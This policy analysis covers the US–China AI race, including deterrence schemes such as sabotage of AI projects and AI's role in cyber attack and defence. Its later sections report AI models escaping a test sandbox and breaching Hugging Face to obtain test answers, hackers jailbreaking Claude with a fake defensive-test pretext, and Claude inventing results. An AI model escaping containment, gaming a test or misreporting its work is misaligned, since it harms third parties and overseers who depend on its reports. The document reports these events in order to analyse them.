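The lead in the model is the lead over the nearest rival, which for a US laboratory is usually another US laboratory. The most serious weakness in the argument for a comfortable lead is that pushing China back by a year would not relieve the pressure that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put on each other.

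Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three competing laboratories that take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule limiting research at all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. One laboratory slowing down alone would achieve much less. Making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, would still leave a 53.6% chance of catastrophe. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages.

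The same model casts doubt on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord may reduce the risk through better safety work but will not slow the race.

An agreement between the two countries could achieve more than a small lead could, but one of them might break it. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster without an agreement is 80%, and the expected payoffs are 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower. If both agreed to be completely safe, the leader would get 1 and the follower 0.5. But the follower could then cheat and win with a safety level just below 0.9, for a payoff of almost 0.9. The follower has this temptation whenever the lead is smaller than the enmity,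 which is when the two sides most need an agreement. An agreement would therefore need inspections and penalties strong enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

*The IAEA Solution* proposes a pact that might enforce itself, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology in return. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that two states may even stop racing out of self-interest if they fear a catastrophe enough. When the states are nearly level and less afraid, both race. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps going. It is easier for both to pause when the winner stands to gain less, so doubts about whether AI can bring a decisive advantage are a reason for restraint.

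Neither a lead over China nor an agreement is enough by itself to make AI development safe. If the United States is six months ahead, no single company can spend those months on testing without its American competitors overtaking it. A rule that bound all US companies could make them all use part of the lead for testing, without waiting for China to agree. Without such rules, the United States has no reliable way to use its lead to make AI safer, though opponents of regulation say the rules would forfeit the lead.

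## Parity, deterrence and the risk of a preventive attack

A country that expects to lose the AI race could attack the leader's data centres before the lead becomes decisive. It would have less reason to do so if it could still defend itself after losing the race. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and within about 25 years US policy moved from relying on superiority to accepting parity.

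### From superiority to parity in the Cold War

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That test ended the US monopoly but did not bring parity, although TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* dates parity from about then. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States still had several thousand nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union, which had only a few hundred that could reach the United States.

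Many Americans had wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. After it launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US intelligence forecast that it could have hundreds of these missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had.

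Kennedy expanded the US missile force anyway, which gave Soviet leaders another reason to build more missiles. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another feel less safe, so both arm. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

President Richard Nixon said in 1969 that he preferred "sufficiency" to "superiority" or "parity". He meant having enough weapons to deter an attack, whatever the other side had. In 1972 the United States agreed to freeze its missile launchers at about 1,710 and the Soviet Union at about 2,350. Nixon could accept the lower number because the United States had more bombers and warheads. Congress asked for equal limits in future treaties, and in 1974 the two governments agreed that each could have a combined total of up to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers.

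Nuclear parity between the United States and the Soviet Union was fairly stable because each could retaliate even after a surprise attack. If a country hides 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all (0.99^200). On average, two would survive to hit the attacker's cities. Beyond a certain number, extra weapons also add little to the damage a defender can do in return. The Pentagon estimated in 1968 that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy 76% of Soviet industry and that 800 would destroy 77%. The two countries also agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences strictly, so neither could hope to block the other's retaliation.

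In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker.

The US–Soviet arms race continued after the two countries reached parity. Their combined nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, and both looked for ways to escape their vulnerability. Mazarr argues in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that their leaders nevertheless always understood that a large nuclear strike would be futile.

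Scholars still disagree about whether nuclear superiority gave a country any advantage. In 1982, six of Kennedy's former advisers wrote that it had made no significant difference in the Cuban missile crisis. Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that the country with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way in a nuclear crisis. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in the same year that countries with nuclear weapons were no more likely than others to succeed when they made threats. The two studies counted different events, and there have been too few nuclear crises to settle the matter statistically.

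### Nuclear retaliation and AI

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious means of secure retaliation in an AI rivalry. If Fearon is right that a country without AGI could keep its nuclear forces safe, China could have much worse AI than the United States and still be at parity in the sense that matters for survival.

An article from West Point's Modern War Institute partly supports this. It predicts that AI will help find submarines, for instance by detecting tiny changes in water temperature, but will also help hide them. Underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signature, and fake images could mislead the enemy's satellites. The contest between hiding and finding would speed up, and any advantage might be brief and hard to assess. According to the article, constant uncertainty about whose forces are safe could intensify arms racing, although it could also make a first strike less tempting.

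Nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are very high. China would not start a nuclear war if US companies took its export markets or US hackers broke into some of its networks. A nuclear-armed country far behind in AI could therefore be safe from invasion and still lose a great deal. Having the second-best AI model is not enough to deter such actions, because it does not guarantee that the country could do serious harm in return.

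### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on the vulnerability of AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang founded Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argued that it would arise by itself, though governments could make it more stable. It works in four steps:

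1. One country gets close to fully automating AI research, which could take it to superintelligence and leave its rivals at its mercy.
2. A rival finds out, through spying or agreed inspections.
3. The rival threatens sabotage and, if necessary, begins it. It might first interfere secretly with training, then launch open cyberattacks, then strike data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.
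4. The leading country expects to lose its project, so it holds back and negotiates.

Cold War deterrence depended on retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on attacking first, so Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the Cold War logic it borrows. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat of sabotage works even if the victim cannot tell who carried it out.

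Iran is a doubtful precedent for a rivalry between nuclear powers, because it had no nuclear weapons. China's own history is a closer one. In 1963 and 1964 US officials considered attacking the Chinese nuclear programme, but President Lyndon Johnson's administration decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States thus let a hostile country acquire a weapon that could destroy American cities, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

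Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China's sabotage then delays US AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

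Multiplying these estimates gives a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The estimates are personal judgements. Raising each by ten points would increase the result to 39%, and lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 15%.

### Whether a rival would notice, and what it would believe

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Even a nuclear test leaves evidence. In 1949, US and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the Soviet explosion on paper filters, though some senior US officials did not believe the evidence at first. The Modern War Institute doubts there will be any equivalent for the first superintelligent AI.

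AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies who count chips and data centres could miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior US officials for this reason. Spies could also raise a false alarm, for example if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service and the United States thought China was racing to superintelligence. Neither government could safely err in either direction, because a missed breakthrough could mean defeat and a false alarm could mean an unnecessary war.

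METR needed the company's own data on unreleased models to see the speed-up at Anthropic clearly, and a foreign intelligence service would have to steal such data.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, argues that the proposal's reasoning is circular. Its supporters say the threat of sabotage would persuade countries to allow inspections, but a country cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect.

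Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise red line. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no country has tested the threshold. They also think spying would be easy, because security at most laboratories is lax. That may be true, but lax security would also make it easier for Chinese spies to steal from those laboratories. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM should want US laboratories to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity. Supporters of a US lead want the strongest security possible, so the United States cannot fully pursue both policies.

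Even with perfect information, China's leaders would not turn to sabotage if they did not expect superintelligence to matter so much. AGI is not the main goal in China's published plans, and Mazarr finds that Chinese experts see no decisive moment approaching. For now, China's leaders seem unlikely to attack over AGI.

Their beliefs could change, partly because of what Americans tell them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* that informing leaders about powerful AI could be dangerous, because the race makes war more likely if they believe in it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI as a weapon. The US government has little control over how AI is promoted, since AI companies attract investors by promising that their technology will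 transform the world.

### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets. The data centres are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. MIRI expects sabotage to cause delays but not to stop a project, because developers save their progress and could resume training from the last good copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them.

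However, a delay might be enough for China. The US lead is about six months on many measures, so sabotage that set US laboratories back by that long could erase it if Chinese laboratories kept working. The United States would then have a strong reason to sabotage Chinese laboratories in return.

Preventing the attempt is harder than delaying it. Suppose superintelligence is worth *V* to the leading country and it has a chance *s* of succeeding despite sabotage. If it fails, it ends up worse off by *K* than if it had never tried. It will hold back only if

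(1 − s)K > sV.

With a 20% chance of success, *K* has to be more than a quarter of *V*. Sabotage that hits only the AI project costs the leader little more than the money it has spent, which is small compared with the prospect of dominating the world. The rival can increase *K* by threatening other targets, but that also increases the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined country, because the country would have to spend money protecting its project and each act of sabotage would be a warning that worse could follow.

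Mazarr argues that the larger threats are not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues warned that MAIM could become "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, not from their proposal, and that rules about what would provoke sabotage are safer than no rules. They are right that the temptation to attack would exist without MAIM. But a public doctrine of sabotage could make such attacks seem normal, and Hendrycks and Khoja want international norms to become more accepting of them.

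Very fast progress could leave no time for any of this. Truman announced the first Soviet nuclear test 25 days after it happened. If automated research produced superintelligence within days, a rival that took that long to reach a conclusion would be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts allow months or years. Delaney points out that very slow progress would also undermine MAIM, because the leader might never get far enough ahead to threaten anyone.

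### Whether a lead deters an attack or invites one

Supporters of supremacy expect a clear lead to keep the peace. Anthropic, for example, thinks a large US lead in AI would deter Chinese aggression. A rival far behind has little hope of winning a war, and the leader can use its better AI to protect its laboratories. On this view, parity is more dangerous because each side may think it could win.

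The opposite view is that the most dangerous time is when a country is approaching supremacy. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a country that believes it is losing, rightly or wrongly, might resort to extreme measures. Mueller cites Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation and was ruined by the war that followed.

Both views can be right, because an attack depends less on how large the lead is than on how the rival expects it to change. Let *w* be what the rival could expect to gain or keep by fighting now, *c* the cost of the war, and *l* what it would have if it waited. It has a reason to attack when

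w − c > l.

A large but steady lead need not satisfy this condition, since waiting makes the rival no worse off. A lead growing towards supremacy lowers *l*. Nuclear weapons make *c* enormous for an open war, which is why a missile attack on American data centres is unlikely, but *c* is much lower for a secret cyberattack or an unexplained fire. Mueller thinks such small attacks are the hardest to deter, and that they could escalate if the victim found out who was responsible.

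Americans have considered such attacks too. In a study for CNAS, Stokes advised the US government to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China was about to reach AGI first. Chinese strategists can presumably imagine attacking the United States for the same reason. Iran has already attacked data centres in war, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

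An article for the Lowy Institute predicts that the fear of losing would instead make both countries rush out unsafe systems. The prediction assumes that the winner takes everything. Doubts that victory would be decisive weaken the motives both to attack and to race.

A limited lead should therefore provoke China less than a bid for supremacy, provided that Chinese leaders believe the lead will stay limited. Convincing them is difficult. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that any promise would bind a country that had become dominant.

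### Managing many small shifts

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is based on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. If so, no single moment would give either country absolute power. The evidence from 2026 fits this fairly well, because progress has been very fast but no model has suddenly become far more capable than all the others. This pattern could change if AI research became fully automated.

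He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States watch China's progress closely, avoid falling decisively behind and make American society harder to disrupt. He considers the last measure the most important. It includes spreading out and protecting data centres, improving cybersecurity, and preparing essential services to keep running after an attack. A country that could absorb an attack and still retaliate would be closer to having the secure ability to retaliate that existed in the Cold War.

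Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also make resilience their priority in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. A related RAND study suggests that resilience may even bring an advantage, because a country that lost the race to advanced AI could later overtake a less resilient winner.

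MAIM requires data centres to stay vulnerable, while Mazarr, who favours resilience, wants to harden them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country which hardened its AI projects and refused to negotiate would reveal hostile intentions. Mueller argues that most protective measures, unlike missiles or bombers, threaten nobody. That is true of a data centre that runs hospital records, but a rival that feared superintelligence would see a well-protected training site as a threat. Resilience could therefore create its own security dilemma, though probably a milder one than a standing threat of sabotage would.

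### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

The Cold War superpowers could count each other's missile silos by satellite, so they could write parity into a treaty as a number. AI is much harder to count. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look alike and are closely connected. Inspectors who examined an AI model closely enough to rule out military use might also learn commercial secrets and military weaknesses, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's army.

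*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Some give a more hopeful assessment of inspections that concentrate on chips. Chips are physical objects and few companies make the best ones, although they emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them. Counting them would show how much computing a country could do, but not how good its algorithms were.

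AI is also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A country that stole a bomb design in the 1940s still had to spend years producing uranium or plutonium, whereas a thief who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. This makes a long monopoly less likely and gives a country that is behind less reason to attack, since it may be able to catch up by stealing. It also means that even if two governments agreed on parity, the same abilities could spread to countries and groups outside the agreement.

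Most AI development is civilian, and private companies lead it. Unlike limits on missiles, limits on AI could slow economic growth and medical research in both countries. A strike on a data centre might also cut off businesses and public services that had nothing to do with the race. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests building data centres in remote areas to reduce the number of deaths, but customers elsewhere would still lose service.

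According to Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. If the same reasoning applies to AI, China is unlikely to accept an agreement that makes a US lead permanent, and the United States is unlikely to stop pursuing one while its leaders think they can win.

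## How AI changes cyber attack and cyber defence

AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, already do most of the work in some hacking campaigns that investigators link to China. Defenders use the same kinds of models to find flaws in their software. AI speeds up every stage of an attack, but it speeds up some stages of defence much more than others.

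### The stages of an intrusion

A spy who wants to steal a government's files over the internet has to choose targets, find a way in, get from the first computer to the important ones, then copy the files or keep access for later. All of this used to take skilled people a lot of time.

| Stage | What AI makes faster, cheaper or possible without experts |
|---|---|
| Studying targets | Agents examine many organisations at once and pick out the weak ones |
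| Getting in | Models find flaws and write exploits, which used to take specialists |
| Spreading through the network | Agents map unfamiliar systems and try another route when one fails |
| Stealing data | Models sort the stolen files by their value to an intelligence service |
| Staying hidden | Agents rewrite malicious software when security products detect it |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models up to August 2026, finds that the speed and reach AI adds across all the stages of an attack together are a greater danger than its ability to write exploits, the focus of public discussion. Many intruders do not need a new flaw. In October 2026, for example, one group got into a Greek government body's email with keys from a 2022 copy of its mail server's directory. Apparently nobody had replaced the keys since 2022.

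*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes two campaigns in which a person chose the targets and goals, and a language model decided which commands to run. In the smaller campaign, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the attackers broke in by hand and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed an agent, gaining control of the administrators' accounts took three to four days.

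### The stages of defence

Defenders can use AI to harden systems before an attack and to detect, investigate and respond to intruders, according to the AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

Hardening has the best public evidence. In a month-long trial described in the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, staff from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan their published code. They recorded 407 findings, some of which they already knew about, and then repaired all the critical weaknesses. The models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding the salaries of the experts who checked the results.

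AI models can help detect intrusions by reading far more activity records than a person can. Anthropic reports that one bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. AI can also help respond to an attack by working out what an intruder has reached, but a person still has to decide, for example, whether to shut down a hospital's network to get the intruder out.

### Why repair is slower than discovery

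Knowledge of a flaw is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner, but the owner has much more to do. The attacker needs one working exploit and one unpatched target. The owner must confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, test it and release it, and then every user has to install it.

Releasing a fix can help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. If a hospital takes 30 days to install a fix and an attacker needs 20 days to turn it into an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days, and a better tool for finding flaws would not shorten that exposure.

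The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned of this shrinking interval in June 2026. They were especially worried about operational systems, such as those that run machinery, because many have long update cycles. Old systems that no longer receive fixes are worse still.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, instead of releasing it to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find flaws in that software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the founding partners. In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.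 Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects for vulnerabilities and published figures for each step from discovery to repair.

| Open-source flaws, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
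| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had repaired | 75 |

About 91% of the model's findings that people checked were real flaws. But maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. That figure somewhat understates the pace of repair, because many reports were recent and Anthropic probably missed some repairs. Still, several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

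Companies that repair their own code have fixed flaws faster than open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. The comparison is rough because those flaws were of every severity, but it supports Anthropic's explanation that open-source repairs take longer because they usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic sells both the models and the security product, so it benefits if people believe that everyone needs AI to keep up.

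### Firefox and the HackerOne contest

Mozilla's figures for the Firefox browser are the best evidence that a defender can keep up. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with 271 of the April bugs and rated 180 of those high-severity. Its AI-assisted search also found a 20-year-old flaw.

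More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla also had to build a system around the model to test each suspected bug, remove duplicates and pass the rest to engineers. Earlier models had raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale.

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (TechRepublic, *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI*, 2026). He argues that the number of defects is finite, so defenders can find them all (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*). This would be true of a program that never changed, but programmers keep adding code to Firefox, so Mozilla plans to have AI scan each change as they add it.

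The number of repairs also overstates how much safer Firefox became. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser, and Mozilla does not test whether each flaw would work in a real attack. In some cases the model failed because an earlier change to Firefox's design had blocked a whole type of attack, which protects users even from flaws that nobody has found.

Few organisations have staff like Mozilla's. A small water company, for example, cannot rewrite the software it buys, so it depends on its supplier to produce a fix and on its own technicians to install it.

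A hacking contest in the summer of 2026 showed that defenders do not always need the best model. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai won the three-month HackerOne contest with open-weight models from Z.ai. Contestants looked for flaws in the live networks of government agencies, banks, airlines and other organisations. In the British trial, many models at or near the frontier also did about equally well at scanning code if people set up the work properly. Attackers can download Z.ai's models too, so the contest is also evidence of what attackers could do.

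### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running a defensive test. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

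Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from studying the targets to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check everything, and only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. They mostly used ordinary open-source tools, so AI mainly saved labour, and a large enough team could have done the same without it.

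China's foreign ministry accused Anthropic of making the claim without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Anthropic's report does not explain how the company linked the group to the Chinese state, so outsiders cannot check that link. The report's account of how the hackers used Claude is more reliable, because Anthropic could see their requests.

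### Later attacks

Criminals took up the same methods. In May 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit it believed was developed with AI's help. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably spoiled the attack, and the software's maker has since fixed the flaw. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking spy group whose AI agents noticed when security products detected its malware and then altered the malware until it went undetected. Detection used to force attackers into slow, expensive work, and Anthropic thinks AI is shifting that burden back onto defenders.

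In July 2026, up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwan's government over four days. Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models* that they mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm that investigated the attack could not tell which model the attackers had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry did not say who was responsible.

The larger campaign that Zorz describes began in October. The security firm CrowdStrike found that a Chinese-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, using a system called ARTEX that ran mostly on DeepSeek models. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group later operated inside nine of them, though the true number may be higher. Judging by these figures, AI seems so far to have increased the number of attempts more than the rate of success. That is still a large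 gain for attackers, because one who succeeds against one target in 20 would break into about ten organisations by attacking 200, but only one or two by attacking 30.

In December, The New York Times linked the AI-powered tool ARTEX and suspected Chinese hackers to breaches at several US agencies, including the CIA and the FBI. The CIA system reportedly breached was unclassified. According to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, China's embassy in Washington denied the claim and called for new international rules. The FBI had warned in November that intruders using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access within three hours, but Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the alert did not mention these breaches or blame China for them. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports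 that a Chinese engineer released ARTEX to help organisations defend themselves.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The two Chinese operations that worried US officials most before 2025 did not depend on AI. One was the work of Volt Typhoon, a group that Microsoft named and exposed in May 2023. In February 2024, US agencies said that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam, a US territory with important military bases. It had been inside some of those networks for at least five years. The group used stolen passwords and tools already on the victims' computers, so its activity looked like normal administration. Many of the targets had little intelligence value, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war.

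Salt Typhoon, which became public in 2024, was mainly espionage. Hackers broke into at least nine US telecommunications companies, collected records of who had called whom, and listened to some calls by people in politics and government. They also reached systems the companies used to carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

Volt Typhoon's access would be valuable in a crisis because an intruder already inside a power company can act within hours. Breaking in can take months, and the company will be on its guard once the crisis begins. If China attacked Taiwan, failures at ports, railways or power stations could slow the movement of US forces or persuade Americans that defending the island was not worth it. The possibility of such failures might be enough to make a US president hesitate. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that many experts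 believe China is preparing for this kind of disruption.

However, access to a network does not guarantee that an attacker can do serious damage. An intruder in a power company's office network may be unable to reach the machinery, engineers may restore power quickly, and the attacker cannot rehearse on the real system. The defender may also find the intruder before the attack. An attacker who fears this has a reason to act early, which makes a crisis more dangerous.

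Access for espionage looks much the same as access for sabotage until someone uses it. A government that finds an intruder in its electricity grid has to consider the possibility of sabotage, even if the intruder only wanted information. Both countries therefore have a reason to gain access to each other's networks in case they need it, which creates a security dilemma.

AI could let one group keep hidden access to many more networks, but it could also help defenders find intruders whose behaviour is slightly unusual. Repairing software faster would help less against an operation like Volt Typhoon, because fixing the original flaw does not remove an intruder who already has a valid password.

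### China's accusations against the United States

China makes similar accusations. In 2022, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company 360 accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aerospace and defence research. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province. That October, the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had spent years breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the official time that China's communications, finance and power systems rely on. Sabotage there could have had widespread effects, so the accusation resembles the American one about Volt Typhoon.

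The virus centre also claimed in 2024 that US agencies had invented the Chinese link to Volt Typhoon to get money from Congress. This is hard to believe, because agencies from all the Five Eyes countries signed the warning about the group. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had told Americans indirectly, at a private meeting, that the infrastructure attacks were connected to US support for Taiwan.

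The United States does hack China, as China alleges. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei, and Trump responded to the December 2026 reports by saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us." Outsiders cannot confirm most of China's specific accusations, because China has published less technical evidence than Western governments and security firms usually do.

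### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models had carried out the attack during an internal test. The models, one of them unreleased and running without the usual safety filters, had escaped from an isolated test environment. They then attacked Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold the answers to the test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

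Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. Its investigators had trouble analysing the attack with frontier models because the models' safety filters blocked the malicious code they needed to study. They used an open-weight model on their own computers instead. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender".

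In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) writes that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, but the incidents show that an attack no longer needs a human attacker with a motive.

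Investigators usually identify an attacker by motive, skill, tools and infrastructure, and AI makes all these clues less reliable. Anthropic found that lone activists and criminals could now run campaigns that once required a skilled team, so a sophisticated attack no longer suggests that a government was responsible. In one campaign that Anthropic traced to the Chinese city of Changsha, two of the operators were undergraduates. Some criminals run their attacks through stolen AI accounts, which makes the account's owner look responsible. Lee adds that Chinese AI companies do not report misuse of their models, and nobody can monitor an open-weight model that runs on an attacker's own computers.

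If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese officials might have spent those five days believing the US government was behind it. A military laboratory might not have admitted the accident at all. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September could help in such a case, but only if each government believed the other's explanation.

### Attackers, defenders or the fastest adopters

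Microsoft's 2026 digital defence report concluded that attackers had gained the advantage because AI has greatly increased the scale and speed of their attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This is plausible because an attacker can try hundreds of organisations and lose little when most attempts fail, while each defender has to secure old equipment and software from many suppliers and guard against careless employees. AI also sometimes invents results, which is less of a problem for an attacker, who can try again, than for an engineer, whose faulty fix could stop a factory.

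The argument that AI favours defenders relies on advantages that attackers lack. A software company has its own source code and design documents, can search for flaws before it releases a product, and can protect millions of customers with one fix. It can also get early access to the best models, as the Glasswing partners did. Firefox shows that these advantages are real when a well-staffed team controls both the code and the updates.

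According to Metz, experts expect more attacks soon and a better balance later, as defences improve. That is plausible, but defences will not improve by themselves. The Five Eyes agencies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argue that security depends on keeping pace with AI. The British trial supports this view, since organisation and expert judgement mattered more in it than which leading model was used. However, attackers can adopt AI more easily, because they need nobody's permission and do not have to keep a service running while they experiment.

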